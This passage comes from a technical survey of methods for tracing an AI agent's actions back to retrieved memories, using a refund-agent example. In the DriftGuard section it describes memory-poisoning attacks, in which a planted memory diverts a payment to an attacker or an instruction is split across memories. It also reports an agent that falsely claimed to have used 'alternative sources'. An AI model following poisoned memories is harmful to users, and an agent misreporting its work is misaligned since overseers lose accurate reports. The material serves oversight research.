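$$\psi_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\ldots,C_i),\qquad g_i=\psi_i-\psi_{i-1}$$

The gain $g_i$ is the increase in the action's log-probability when component $i$ appears. If the probability of a refund is 0.1 after the customer's message and 0.9 after the agent reads M1, M1's gain is $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.20$. Scoring takes one pass for each component before the action, so the number of passes grows only linearly with the length of the trajectory.

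The gain depends on the order in which the components appear. If the agent finds M1 in one search and M5 in the next, M1 gets 2.20 and M5 gets zero. Reversing the searches would swap these gains. Averaging over the two orders gives each memory 1.10, which is its Shapley value on the log-probability scale. If a single search returned both memories, they would form one component and share one gain.

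Qian and colleagues argue that attribution for agents must follow the order of events. This is reasonable for steps that depend on each other, such as a tool call and its result, but less convincing for two memories that could have arrived in either order, because chance then determines which one gets the credit. If a manager deleted the memory with the highest gain, the other would still produce the same refund.

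The second stage looks for the most influential sentences within a component that had a high gain. Let $H$ be the trajectory up to and including that component. Each sentence $s$ receives two scores:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s)=\log p(a\mid H)-\log p(a\mid H\setminus s)$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid H)$$

Drop measures necessity and Hold measures sufficiency. The final score is their sum, in which the two terms with the full trajectory cancel:

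$$\mathrm{Drop}(s)+\mathrm{Hold}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid H\setminus s)$$

The score therefore compares the action's probability given the sentence alone with its probability given everything except the sentence.

Including sufficiency can help when memories are redundant. Suppose one search returned M1, M4 and M5. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three have a Drop of zero. If the customer's message stays in the context, M1 and M5 each have a Hold of zero, while M4's is $\ln(0.1/0.9)\approx -2.20$, so the sum correctly ranks M1 and M5 above M4. As defined, however, Hold removes the customer's message along with the other memories. A payment call that includes the order number would be very unlikely given any single memory alone, so Hold may partly reflect which memory contains the details of the call rather than which one led to the decision.

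### What the eight trajectories showed

Qian and colleagues tested their method on eight trajectories generated by the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They designed seven of them and took one from GAIA, a benchmark for agents. Memory drove the behaviour in three:

- A financial assistant with instructions to be extremely frugal recommended a 1,000-dollar chair. The user had earlier reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. That report had the highest gain, and the highest-scoring sentence in it was about earning 800 dollars.
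- A delivery agent moved a package from the front door to the garage after the user reported heavy rain. The step in which it retrieved and updated its memory had the highest gain, and the entries for high risk and heavy rain scored highest within it.
- A fitness coach with a preference for heavy lifting recommended gentle exercises to a user with a knee injury. The agent's earlier reply about the injury had the highest gain, and the later memory retrieval also scored high.

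In the finance and fitness cases, the top component was part of the original conversation rather than the later retrieval of it. An order-dependent score would produce this pattern if the retrieved memory mostly repeated text already in the model's context. In a deployed agent, the original conversation has often left the context by the time the agent retrieves a memory of it, so the memory might receive the credit. These cases therefore don't show how well the method works when a memory is the only source of the information.

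The five other trajectories involved tools. In one, an agent could not find a report but still wrote a training manual based on it and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The attribution pointed to the user's request, which had described the report's main findings.

To compare methods for scoring sentences, Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only those that all five marked. A method scores a hit if at least one of its top-ranked sentences is among the sentences kept.

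| Method | Hit with the top sentence | Hit in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Drop and Hold | 93.75% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out (Drop alone) | 81.25% | 93.75% |
| ContextCite | 81.25% | 93.75% |

The percentages correspond to 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the best method may have led by only two cases. A fourth method, based on gradients, ran out of computer memory on the longer trajectories.

The larger problem is that the test relies on human judgement, so its hits measure plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, not faithfulness. Qian and colleagues do not report an erasure test for whole components, although Drop partly serves as one for sentences.

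### Replaying the agent

The methods so far score an action the agent has already taken. They don't show what the agent would have done if a retrieved memory had been different, or how the rest of the task would have gone. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both by replaying the agent. It restores the agent to its state just before an action, changes one retrieved memory and lets the agent continue to the end of the task. A second run continues from the same state with the memory unchanged.

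They then record whether changing the memory changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack from succeeding, prevented a policy violation, or let the agent complete a task that it had otherwise failed. For the refund agent, the relevant effects would be a changed action and, if the refund needed a supervisor's approval, perhaps a prevented violation. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. Their agents retrieve four memories at a time, so each action requires twelve replays with a changed memory, as well as the unchanged runs.

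A language model edits a memory by removing suspected harmful instructions or associations and keeping the harmless facts. This disturbs the context less than deleting the memory, but it depends on the model recognising what is harmful. M1 contains no instruction and looks like an ordinary success story, so the model might leave it unchanged, in which case the replay would not test its influence.

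Pan and colleagues change only one memory at a time, so their method also has trouble with redundant memories. If an attacker plants two complete copies of an instruction, changing either one has no effect, and the method identifies neither. It does identify both memories when the attacker splits an instruction across them and the agent needs both, because changing either one then stops the attack.

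The DriftGuard paper argues that relevance and attention scores cannot identify the memory responsible for an output. In its example of an airline-booking agent, a harmless memory has high relevance and attention scores, while a routine-looking one directs the payment to an attacker. Only changing the second memory prevents the theft of the user's credentials. The example shows how such scores could mislead, but the main experiments compare DriftGuard with language models that rank memories by risk, not with relevance or attention scores.

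Replaying every action would be too slow during normal use, so they trained a smaller model to predict the replay results from the information the agent has before it acts. On MPBench, their hardest benchmark, about 4% of the memories caused one of the four effects when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless memories, the trained model caught 55% of the harmful ones. The best alternative, Claude Opus 5 with a few examples in its prompt, caught 40%. At the trained model's rates, only about one in five flagged memories would be harmful.

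Removing the agent's history from the trained model's input made its predictions worse on all three benchmarks. This fits the idea that a memory's influence depends on the situation as well as on its content. For example, M1 might be harmless when a customer asks for a refund but harmful when they only ask where a parcel is.

A flag from DriftGuard is thus a prediction of influence, which is weaker evidence than a replay. When DriftGuard was tested as a defence, it intervened at a threshold between 0.033 and 0.093, depending on the benchmark, so it could alter a memory that it gave a more than 90% chance of being harmless. This may be a sensible precaution, but a flag does not show that the memory changed the agent's behaviour. Replaying the flagged cases afterwards would give an overseer much better evidence, with a fraction of the computation needed to replay everything.

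### Failing to retrieve and failing to use

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the overseer needs to know whether the agent lacked the right memory or had it but didn't use it. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, separated these failures on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations. They combined three ways of storing the conversations with three ways of searching them. GPT-5-mini answered each question once with five retrieved memories and once with none, and a language model compared both answers with the correct one.

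These are the results for raw pieces of conversation, as percentages of all questions:

| Search method | Memories improved the answer | Memories left the answer unchanged | Wrong because of retrieval | Wrong despite a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 75.7 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 5.4 |
| BM25 | 56.5 | 24.8 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Both, reranked by a language model | 79.0 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 6.2 |

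Across the nine combinations, retrieval failed on 11% to 46% of the questions, while the model failed to use a relevant memory on 4% to 8%. The second range depends partly on how often the model had a relevant memory to use. Excluding questions where retrieval failed, the model failed to use a relevant memory on 6% to 10% of the remainder. Yuan and colleagues conclude that improving retrieval would help more than writing memories in more elaborate ways.

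Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding by Xu and colleagues that coding agents left more than half of the relevant memories unused. A model has to rely on memories to answer questions about a conversation between strangers, because it can rarely guess what they said, whereas a coding agent can often solve a problem by reading the code. Yuan and colleagues' prompt also told the model to answer from the retrieved memories, and an agent with many sources of information may have no such instruction. The low rate of failures in their study may therefore not carry over to an agent deciding whether to issue a refund.

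The percentages also do not cleanly separate the two kinds of failure. Yuan and colleagues count a question as a retrieval failure even if the information was never stored, so some of these failures began when the system wrote its memories. They count a failure as one of use if at least one retrieved memory was relevant, but some questions need several. If the agent retrieved only one of two necessary facts, the fault may lie with retrieval.

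The comparison shows the combined influence of all five memories, not the influence of any single one. The two prompts also differ in their instructions. The prompt with memories instructs the model to try its best even if the information is incomplete, while the prompt without them invites it to say that it doesn't have enough information. Some of the improvement may come from this difference. A cleaner test would use identical instructions and replace the memories with irrelevant ones of similar length.

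An agent can also be wrong to use a memory. *MemCalib* (2026) compares how much each supplied memory should influence an output with how much it actually does, and reports that frontier models frequently give memories too much or too little influence. By this standard, the refund agent gave M1 and M5 too much influence. The paper also compares outputs with and without a memory to find which parts of a response it affected, but cautions that the results for individual tokens may not always be accurate.

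### Word overlap and recall

Because ablation is slow, some systems use a cheaper score. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, estimate how much each retrieved memory contributed to an answer from the words they share:

$$\tau_i=\frac{|\mathrm{words}(a)\cap\mathrm{words}(m_i)|}{|\mathrm{words}(m_i)|}$$

Here $a$ is the answer and $m_i$ is the memory. Suppose the refund agent replies, "Your parcel is late, so I have issued a refund." M1 shares "refund", "late" and "parcel" with this reply, so it scores 3/8. M5 shares only the word "a" and scores 1/8, even though it had the same effect on the refund as M1. M1 would have scored at least 2/8 even if the model had ignored it, because the customer's message was about a late parcel.

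MEMOIR also has a counterfactual version, which removes each memory in turn and measures how the answer changes. On 1,905 questions from LoCoMo, Anand and colleagues compared both scores with evidence recall, which measures whether the search returned the memories needed to answer the question.

| Score | Correlation with evidence recall | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.447 | 6.7 ms |
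| Counterfactual | 0.493 | 67.0 ms |

They conclude that word overlap captures 90.7% of the counterfactual score's correlation in a tenth of the time. This could make it useful for improving retrieval, which is their main purpose. They use it to rank memories higher if they seem to have helped before, which increased recall by 1.5 percentage points in their preferred configuration.

But the correlation doesn't show that either score measures influence. Recall measures only whether the search returned the right memory, so a retrieval would still count as a success if the model ignored that memory.

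The comparison also doesn't show how each memory scored, because Anand and colleagues averaged the scores over the five memories retrieved for each question. If M1 scored 0.9 and the other four scored zero, the average would be 0.18. If M4 had the 0.9 instead, the average and the correlation would be the same. The test therefore cannot detect a method that always gives the highest score to the wrong memory.

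It also doesn't show that the word-overlap and counterfactual scores agree with each other. Two quantities that correlate with a third at 0.447 and 0.493 can have any correlation with each other from about −0.56 to almost 1. Anand and colleagues computed both scores for the same questions, so they could have compared them memory by memory to see whether word overlap is a good substitute for ablation. The counterfactual score would still miss redundant memories, because it is computed by removing only one memory at a time.

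Collecting results over many episodes would reduce the noise in these estimates, but *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that the retrieval process limits which effects a system can learn from its records.

### Signals from inside the model

Other methods estimate influence from the model's internal computations instead of rerunning the model. All of them require access to the weights or to values computed inside the model, which providers of closed models generally do not give customers.

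The most familiar signal is attention. When a model processes a token, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information the head takes from each. Adding up the weights on M1's tokens gives a simple attribution score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads and layers and tested the score by ablation. It performed nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini, so they consider it unreliable.

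Attention can mislead because the information a head takes from a token may have little effect on the output. Information also moves between tokens. If the model reads memory M1 and then writes "I'll refund the customer", the payment call may attend mostly to that sentence, even though M1 led to the call.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry proposed learning how much each attention head should count, rather than averaging over all heads. They do this by fitting the attention weights to the measured effects of ablations. Once this is done for a model, scoring a new output needs no further ablations. In their tests, the method performed about as well as methods that ablate the context many times. A developer who runs an open model could therefore use it to screen every action and save ablation for the important ones. Before relying on it for an agent,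 she would need to check it on the agent's own memories and tool calls.

Gradients measure how much a tiny change in each token's input vector would change the probability of the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested gradients by ablation, and ContextCite did as well or better with 32 ablations. Removing a memory is a much larger change than the ones gradients describe. If M1 and M5 have already raised the probability of a refund to its maximum, a small change to either may have almost no effect, which makes both gradients close to zero. Gradients therefore have much the same trouble with redundancy as removing one memory at a time.

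Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy information from the context into the output. Researchers find them by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. A head scores high if it attends to the word in the hidden sentence that the model is currently copying. To check that these heads matter, researchers disable them and, in a separate run, disable the same number of randomly chosen other heads. Without its retrieval heads, the model loses much of its ability to find the hidden sentence, while disabling the random heads does far less damage.

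This ablates the model rather than the memory. It shows that the heads matter for copying in general, but not that they carried M1's influence in a particular case. The refund contains no text copied from M1. The agent took a lesson from the memory, so a method that looks for copying could miss M1's influence.

Attribution graphs give the most detailed account of how a memory influenced an output. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute made of features that people can label, then trace how those features activate one another between the input and a single output. A graph for the refund might lead from "five stars" through a feature for satisfied customers to the payment call. To check this path, researchers suppress that feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

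The substitute only approximates the model, so some of the influence passes through parts the graph doesn't explain. The usual version also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show what the model did with the information from M1 but not why it attended to M1. Building and reading a graph takes far more effort than removing three memories in every combination, so graphs are better suited to studying a recurring fault than to investigating one refund.

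A manager whose agent runs on a closed model has none of these signals unless the provider supplies them. She can still run the agent with and without M1 and M5 if the system saved the exact context and she replaces the payment tool with a harmless copy.

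## What retrieval logs reveal about a memory's value

Removing M1 and rerunning the agent can show whether M1 led to one particular refund, but a manager deciding whether to keep M1 needs to know how much it raises or lowers the agent's success rate over many cases. M1 may have caused a refund that nobody requested and still help with most complaints. M2, the supervisor rule, did not influence that refund because the agent never received the rule, but it could still be the most valuable memory in the store.

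The manager could in principle measure this value by replaying many past cases with different sets of memories. A deployed agent can rarely do that, because the customers would have to reply again and each set of memories would need its own run. Developers usually have a retrieval log, which records which memories the agent retrieved in each episode and how the episode ended, so many systems estimate value from the log alone.

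### Scores from successes and failures

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes keeping two counters for each memory, one for successful episodes in which the agent retrieved it and one for failed episodes. If the agent retrieved M1 in 100 episodes and 80 went well, M1 scores 0.8. *MemRL* (2026) also learns a value for each memory from the rewards that follow its use. The usual update for such values, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, write it, is

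$$Q_i\leftarrow Q_i+\alpha\,(r-Q_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is the memory's score, $r$ is the reward for the episode and $\alpha$ sets how fast the score changes. Every memory in the context receives the same reward, whether or not it helped. Yang and colleagues divide the average reward $\mu_i$ that such a score estimates into three parts:

$$\mu_i=\theta_i+v_i^0+a_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the memory's own contribution, $v_i^0$ is the reward the agent would have earned without it, and $a_i$ is a bias from the circumstances in which the agent retrieves it. Suppose M4, the note about carrier delays, contributes nothing, and the agent would succeed in 70% of cases without it. If the agent tends to retrieve M4 alongside a useful memory, M4 might score 0.8 and look helpful. Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap. More episodes make the estimate more precise but do not bring it closer to M4's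 true contribution of zero.

The bias can also make good memories look bad. In one of Simsek's simulations, the agent retrieved some memories mainly for hard tasks, and the scores correlated negatively with the memories' true usefulness, at about −0.33. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to about 0.14. M2's score could be too low for the same reason if the agent retrieves it mostly in disputes over expensive parcels.

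### Two explanations for one log

Behnam identifies a problem that would remain even if every case were equally hard. Suppose the store holds only M1 to M4 and the agent retrieves each possible pair once. That makes six episodes. Suppose also that each memory adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, so that an episode with memories $i$ and $j$ succeeds with probability

$$b+v_i+v_j$$

where $b$, the baseline, is the chance of success with no memories. There are five unknown numbers and six episodes, which looks like enough. But now add any amount $s$ to each memory's value and subtract $2s$ from the baseline:

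$$(b-2s)+(v_i+s)+(v_j+s)=b+v_i+v_j$$

The predictions are the same for every pair. With invented numbers and $s=0.2$, these two explanations fit the log equally well:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of M1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of M2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Value of M3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Value of M4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Success with M1 and M2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success with M1 and M3, or M1 and M4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
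| Success with M2 and M3, or M2 and M4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Success with M3 and M4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

M1 is harmful under explanation A and helpful under explanation B. Repeating the six episodes a million times would measure the success rates more precisely but would not help anyone choose between the explanations.

Behnam adds one episode with a single memory and one with three, for which explanations A and B give different predictions. With M1 alone, A predicts success 40% of the time and B 20%. With M1, M2 and M3, A predicts 50% and B 70%. The change lowers the prediction for a single memory by $s$ and raises the prediction for three memories by $s$, so only $s=0$ fits the expected success rates, and those rates determine all four values. Each episode records only one success or failure, so the developer still needs many episodes to estimate the values precisely.

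### The general theorem

The same argument works for any fixed number of memories $k$, with $ks$ subtracted from the baseline. Behnam proves that if every episode retrieves exactly $k$ memories, the log does not determine any memory's value, however many episodes it contains. If each episode ends in success or failure and neither is ever certain, no estimation method is guaranteed to approach the true value as the log grows.

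The theorem defines value as a Shapley value, computed on the success rate averaged over the queries the agent receives. It assumes that the expected outcome depends only on the query and the set of retrieved memories. Behnam also assumes a limit, $d$, on how many memories can have a joint effect. In the four-memory example $d$ is 1, so the effects add up. The theorem holds for every $d$, but the remedy becomes more demanding as $d$ grows, because a log needs at least $d+1$ different retrieval sizes to determine all the separate and joint effects. If pairs of memories interact, it needs at least three.

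Simsek's main simulation retrieved exactly eight of 100 memories in every episode, and after 10,000 episodes the scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true values. This is compatible with the theorem because adding $s$ to every value leaves their order unchanged. The simulation also suited this kind of score because it chose the memories at random and set the chance of success from their average usefulness.

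If pairs of memories can have joint effects, a fixed retrieval size can also make it impossible to rank memories by value from the logs. When the agent always retrieves two memories, M1 is always retrieved with exactly one other, so adding 0.001 to M1's own effect and subtracting 0.001 from its joint effect with each other memory changes no prediction. The Shapley value gives M1 half of each joint effect. In a store of 100 memories, this change therefore lowers M1's value by 0.0485 and every other memory's by only 0.0005, which could move M1 from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

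### Private, inseparable and missing memories

Varying the retrieval size is not always enough to determine every memory's value, because some memories are relevant to only one question. If that question is asked once, it yields only one outcome, which can determine the value of at most one of those memories. M3, "Customer prefers email", might be such a memory if it concerns a customer who writes once a year.

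The agent always retrieves some other memories together. If it retrieves M1 and M5 in exactly the same episodes, adding 0.1 to M1's value and subtracting 0.1 from M5's changes no prediction, so the log can at best determine the sum of their values. To estimate each value separately, an overseer would need to rerun the agent with one memory but not the other.

The agent may also never retrieve a particular memory. *Causal Memory Policy*, a companion paper by Behnam and Wang, points out that adding such a memory to the store or deleting it does not change the output, so an estimate of its value based on these changes is near zero, as it would be for a useless memory. The search never retrieved 54% of the memories needed to answer the test questions on the LongMemEval benchmark, and 67% on LoCoMo. A manager who deleted every memory with an estimated value near zero could therefore delete M2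 because the search had never found it.

### An audit of 14 benchmarks

Behnam checked the logs that 14 memory benchmarks produce, in 55 configurations that differ mainly in how many memories the system retrieves. None of the logs determined the value of any individual memory. In every configuration, the system retrieved the same number of memories for all questions about a given context. In 12 of the benchmarks, each question, document or conversation also had its own memory store.

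The theorem and an extension of it already imply this result for any log with these properties, so the audit shows how common the properties are rather than testing the theorem. Some of the uniformity also comes from the audit itself, because Behnam ran each question once and added retrieval sizes of 3, 5 and 10 to those the benchmarks specify. The benchmarks' designers meant to compare answers, not to value individual memories, so the result is less of a problem for them than for developers who use the benchmarks to show that their system has learned which memories are valuable.

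### LEDGER

Behnam's method, LEDGER, first checks which values the log determines. This check requires only the number of episodes, how often the agent retrieved each memory and, if effects simply add up, how often it retrieved each pair together. LEDGER then estimates the determined values, with confidence intervals, and labels the rest "undetermined". Ordinary regression software can return a number for every memory without showing which numbers are undetermined.

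LEDGER also merges memories that have identical retrieval histories and estimates each group's value. It ignores the memories' text, so it might merge M1 with an unrelated memory and keep M1 and M5 separate. In a test with 992 memories, merging left 869 memories and groups, and the share with a determined value rose from 81.5% to 99.2%.

Finally, LEDGER changes future retrievals so that the next log provides more information about the memories' value. It uses one store for all questions and randomly chooses whether to retrieve three, five or eight memories. From the 20 memories most similar to the query, it fills one, two or three places with those it has retrieved least often and the rest with the most similar. If a memory qualifies both ways, LEDGER retrieves slightly fewer memories.

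Behnam tested this on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each come with about ten paragraphs, by pooling the paragraphs of 300 questions into one store and asking each question 24 times. LEDGER determined 79.7% of the values, while ordinary ranking with the same three set sizes determined 0.1%. Ordinary ranking did badly because its sets are nested. The top three memories for a question are also in its top five and top eight, so the log never shows what happens without them.

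| Benchmark | Change in accuracy with LEDGER | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −2.6 points | −4.2 to −0.9 |
| LongMemEval | +0.8 points | −1.9 to +3.8 |
| LoCoMo | +2.7 points | +1.0 to +4.4 |

LEDGER's accuracy loss on HotpotQA came from questions for which ordinary ranking had already found all the evidence. On these questions, LEDGER sometimes replaced a needed paragraph with a rarely retrieved one, and accuracy fell by 6.9 points. Accuracy changed little on the other questions. Determining 98% or more of the values by choosing memories at random from the whole store was much worse, lowering accuracy by at least 13.3 points.

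On two LoCoMo conversations, LEDGER determined only 32.1% of the values, compared with 19.3% for ordinary ranking with varied sizes, so the gain on LoCoMo should not be read together with the 79.7%.

### How far to trust the remedy

The paper is a recent preprint, which matters less for the theorem than for LEDGER, because anyone can check the central argument with the four-memory table. LEDGER's results depend on particular datasets, models and settings, and some of Behnam's predictions failed. Before the experiments, Behnam registered the claim that LEDGER's retrieval would lose almost no accuracy, but withdrew it after the HotpotQA result.

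The experiments on real questions also assume that memories' effects add up. This weakens the positive result, because an additive model cannot represent redundant memories such as M1 and M5. Including the joint effects of pairs in the HotpotQA test would have meant estimating about 4.4 million effects from 7,200 episodes. The assumption does not weaken the negative result, because a value that is undetermined when joint effects are ignored is still undetermined when they are included.

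Few agents receive the same question 24 times. LEDGER's reported cost also leaves out the effects of sharing a store. On LongMemEval, replacing a separate store for each question with a shared one lowered accuracy by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the answering model. In a customer-service agent, a shared store could also expose one customer's memories to another.

Determined values do not necessarily lead to better decisions either. In a simulation, LEDGER's values tracked the true ones more closely than average rewards did, with a rank correlation of 0.892 on the 31 of 40 memories it reported, against 0.724. But when Behnam kept only the top-ranked 30% of memories, the store chosen by average reward succeeded in 7.14 of 300 episodes, compared with 5.52 for LEDGER's and 6.48 for the one chosen by true values. Adding up individual values may be a poor way to choose a set of memories, but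 with so few successes, these differences are weak evidence.

A manager may not need the undetermined quantity. Top-k retrieval would replace a deleted M1 with the next-ranked memory, so *Causal Memory Policy* compares the outcome with M1 in the context to the outcome with that memory in its place. Both contexts have the same size, so the theorem doesn't rule out measuring the effect of this swap. But if every memory in the store does harm, swaps cannot show that the agent would do better with none. In the additive example, a few episodes without memories would be enough to find this out, because they measure the baseline directly.

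Averaging a memory's value over all queries can also hide its importance to a few of them. M2, for example, might have a low average value and still be essential whenever a parcel costs more than 50 euros. On LoCoMo, most of the needed memories mattered for only one question in thirty. When *Causal Memory Policy* estimated a memory's value for each question separately, a needed memory outscored an unneeded one 78.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for values averaged over questions.

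Developers who can rerun the agent can measure a memory's effect more directly. *Memory as Belief* (2026) ablates the retrieved memories one at a time. *MemCredit* (2026) uses controlled interventions to measure how memories affect a web agent's decisions, then trains a small model to predict those effects. Leaving out one memory also provides data at a second retrieval size, k − 1, whereas a top-k log only covers k.

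### Agents that run their own searches

Behnam's experiments retrieve memories once per question, so applying the theorem to agents that run their own searches is an inference. An agent with grep may find one memory in one episode, six in another and none in a third. The fixed-size theorem does not apply to such an agent unless the host program always fills the context with the same number of memories.

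The log may still not determine the memories' values. An agent that always begins with the same search will keep retrieving the same memories together. If each extra search only adds to them, the retrieved sets will be nested, like those in the HotpotQA test. A developer can check for the baseline problem by looking for weights, one per memory, that add up to exactly 1 across the retrieved memories in every episode. In a top-2 log, a weight of one half for each memory does this. If such weights exist, the log does not determine the value of any memory with a nonzero weight.

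Passing this check doesn't make the estimates correct, because the agent may search more in hard cases. Suppose it reads one memory in easy cases and succeeds 90% of the time, and reads four in hard cases and succeeds 50% of the time. Even if the memories have no effect, an additive model would attribute the 40-point drop to the three extra memories, or about 13 points each. LEDGER avoids this error by choosing the retrieval size at random. For an agent that searches with grep, a developer could similarly withhold a random part of the search results in a small share of low-risk cases.

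## Tracing a memory back to its source

Suppose the reruns show that M1, "Refund for late parcel customer gave five stars", led the agent to issue the refund. The manager still doesn't know whether M1 is right, because the model that summarised the earlier case may have linked the rating to the refund without evidence.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents accumulate such guesses. When an agent learns from past work, the only feedback is often whether each run succeeded or failed. A run contains many actions, and the result doesn't show which of them mattered, so the lesson the model writes is a guess.

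### What a provenance record contains

To check M1, the manager needs its provenance record. With invented details, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for M1 | What the manager can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Case 311, messages 4 to 27 | Whether the customer praised the refund or something else |
| Author | A language model, summarising messages by the customer and an operator | Whether a person stated the lesson or a model inferred it |
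| Time | Case closed on 3 March, memory written on 4 March | Whether the refund rules have changed since |
| Later edits | Shortened on 2 May by an automatic clean-up, old text kept | Whether the edit removed "approved by a supervisor" |

Agent Zero Memory, Zhu and Wu's system, keeps much of this information. Every item has an origin, a creation time that nobody can change, and a pointer that leads to the original conversation turn or file, sometimes through intermediate summaries. The origin shows whether the item came from a model's inference, a dialogue, a document, a scan or manual entry, but the definition has no field for the individual author. When a fact changes, the system adds a new dated record and keeps the old one, so a manager could see both the current refund limit and the one that applied in March.

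Zhu and Wu report that several other systems lose this history. Mem0 replaces the old value when it updates a memory. Memobase deletes the raw messages after processing them, which makes it impossible to trace a fact to its source. Zep marks an outdated fact as invalid but keeps it. These descriptions come from the developers of a competing system, so they are worth checking against the current products.

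Agent Zero Memory also lets the model cite only items that it opened while preparing the answer. At least one cited item must support each claim, and the model must decline to answer if it cannot meet these conditions. Zhu and Wu claim that this "citation lock" structurally excludes fabrication. Software can enforce the first rule by tracking which items the model opened, but whether an item supports a claim is a matter of judgement. A model could open M1, cite it and still misread it. If M1 itself is wrong, an answer that cites it accurately repeats the error. Zhu and Wu's experiments varied the answering model and the search method but never removed the source records, so the system's high benchmark scores don't show how much those records contribute.

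### WikiTrace

Lee and colleagues tested what source records contribute. Their system, WikiTrace, stores memories in three linked layers. The top layer holds short lessons, each with a description of when it applies. Each lesson links to a diagnosis of why its run succeeded or failed, and both link to the raw run, which contains every action and observation. A model looks at one run at a time and writes at most three lessons for each. WikiTrace never merges, edits or deletes lessons.

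At the start of a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three past runs most similar to the task. It can open the diagnoses and raw runs as read-only files. Its instructions are to open them if a lesson lacks necessary details, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails.

To find out how memories cause harm, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. The failures came from five memory methods, including WikiTrace and a version with the same lessons but no links. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one and judged the cause.

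| Cause, according to the judge | All five methods | Lessons alone | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| The agent applied a valid memory outside its scope | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| The agent misused a valid memory | 45 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent followed a valid memory but overlooked a better one | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to a memory | 171 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 355 | 62 | 46 |

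The first four causes account for 184 failures, or 52%. In one of these failures, a simulated household robot had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. A lesson stated that such tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is beside it or in the robot's hand. The agent switched on the lamp next to the vase and declared the task finished, but it needed to be holding the vase. One of the runs behind the lesson contradicted it, because the lamp was on with a pencil beside it from turn 4, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil at turn 8. Anyone who followed a link from the lesson to that run could have found the mistake.

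Lee and colleagues then tested the agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on eight sets of tasks, including science experiments, crafting in Minecraft, everyday tasks in phone apps and customer service for a shop. They ran each version three times.

| | No memory | Lessons alone | Lessons with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Score on customer service | 86.8 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
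| Failures on previously solved tasks | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

In the last row, a task counts as previously solved if the agent succeeded in at least two of three earlier runs without memory. When the agent ran again without memory, it failed 9.7% of these tasks purely because its behaviour varies. Both versions with lessons failed less often, so memory did not necessarily cause the failures that occurred with it. The 171 cases in which the judge found no link to a memory are consistent with this explanation.

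About half of the 3.2-point average gain from adding links comes from the two Minecraft sets, where results also varied most between trials. On customer service, the setting closest to the refund agent, agents scored lower with lessons alone than with no memory, and higher with linked lessons than with no memory. But the scores with linked lessons there had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across trials, larger than either difference.

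### The judge and the choice to check

The 52% figure depends on the judge's reading of transcripts. The judge could blame a memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to it, or if the agent followed the memory's steps and departed from what it had done in a run without memory. That run was a separate attempt, so some departures would have occurred by chance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, which may differ from what produced the outcome. The judge names a specific memory in each case, so a developer could test a sample of its verdicts by removing the named memory and rerunning each task several times.

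In the three text-based benchmarks, the agent opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. It outscored the version without links by 10.4 points when it checked a source after a problem, such as a blocked action or a doubt about a lesson, and by 3.7 points when it checked with nothing wrong. The agent chose when to check, so these runs may also have differed in other ways, which makes the benefit of the links harder to interpret.

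WikiTrace beat lessons alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points even in runs where the agent never opened a source. In those runs, the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to source access, but only WikiTrace included instructions about when to go back and check a lesson, which may have made the agent more selective. Giving the lessons-only version similar instructions, without any source files, would show how much of the gain comes from the instructions alone.

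The agent would have little reason to follow M1's link, because M1 came from a case that ended well, M5 is consistent with it, the agent already knows how to issue a refund, and the payment produces no error message. The link would still be valuable to the manager, who can follow it after a complaint whether or not the agent did. However, WikiTrace leaves her with a problem because it puts every lesson into the context, which works for a few hundred short lessons but not for a store so large that the agent has to retrieve a selection.

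### Finding the operation that introduced an error

A source link can show that a memory is wrong without showing how it became wrong. Suppose M2 correctly read "Refunds above 50 euros need a supervisor" until an update changed 50 to 500. The agent then tells an operator that a 60-euro refund needs no approval. To prevent similar errors, a developer has to find that update among thousands of other operations.

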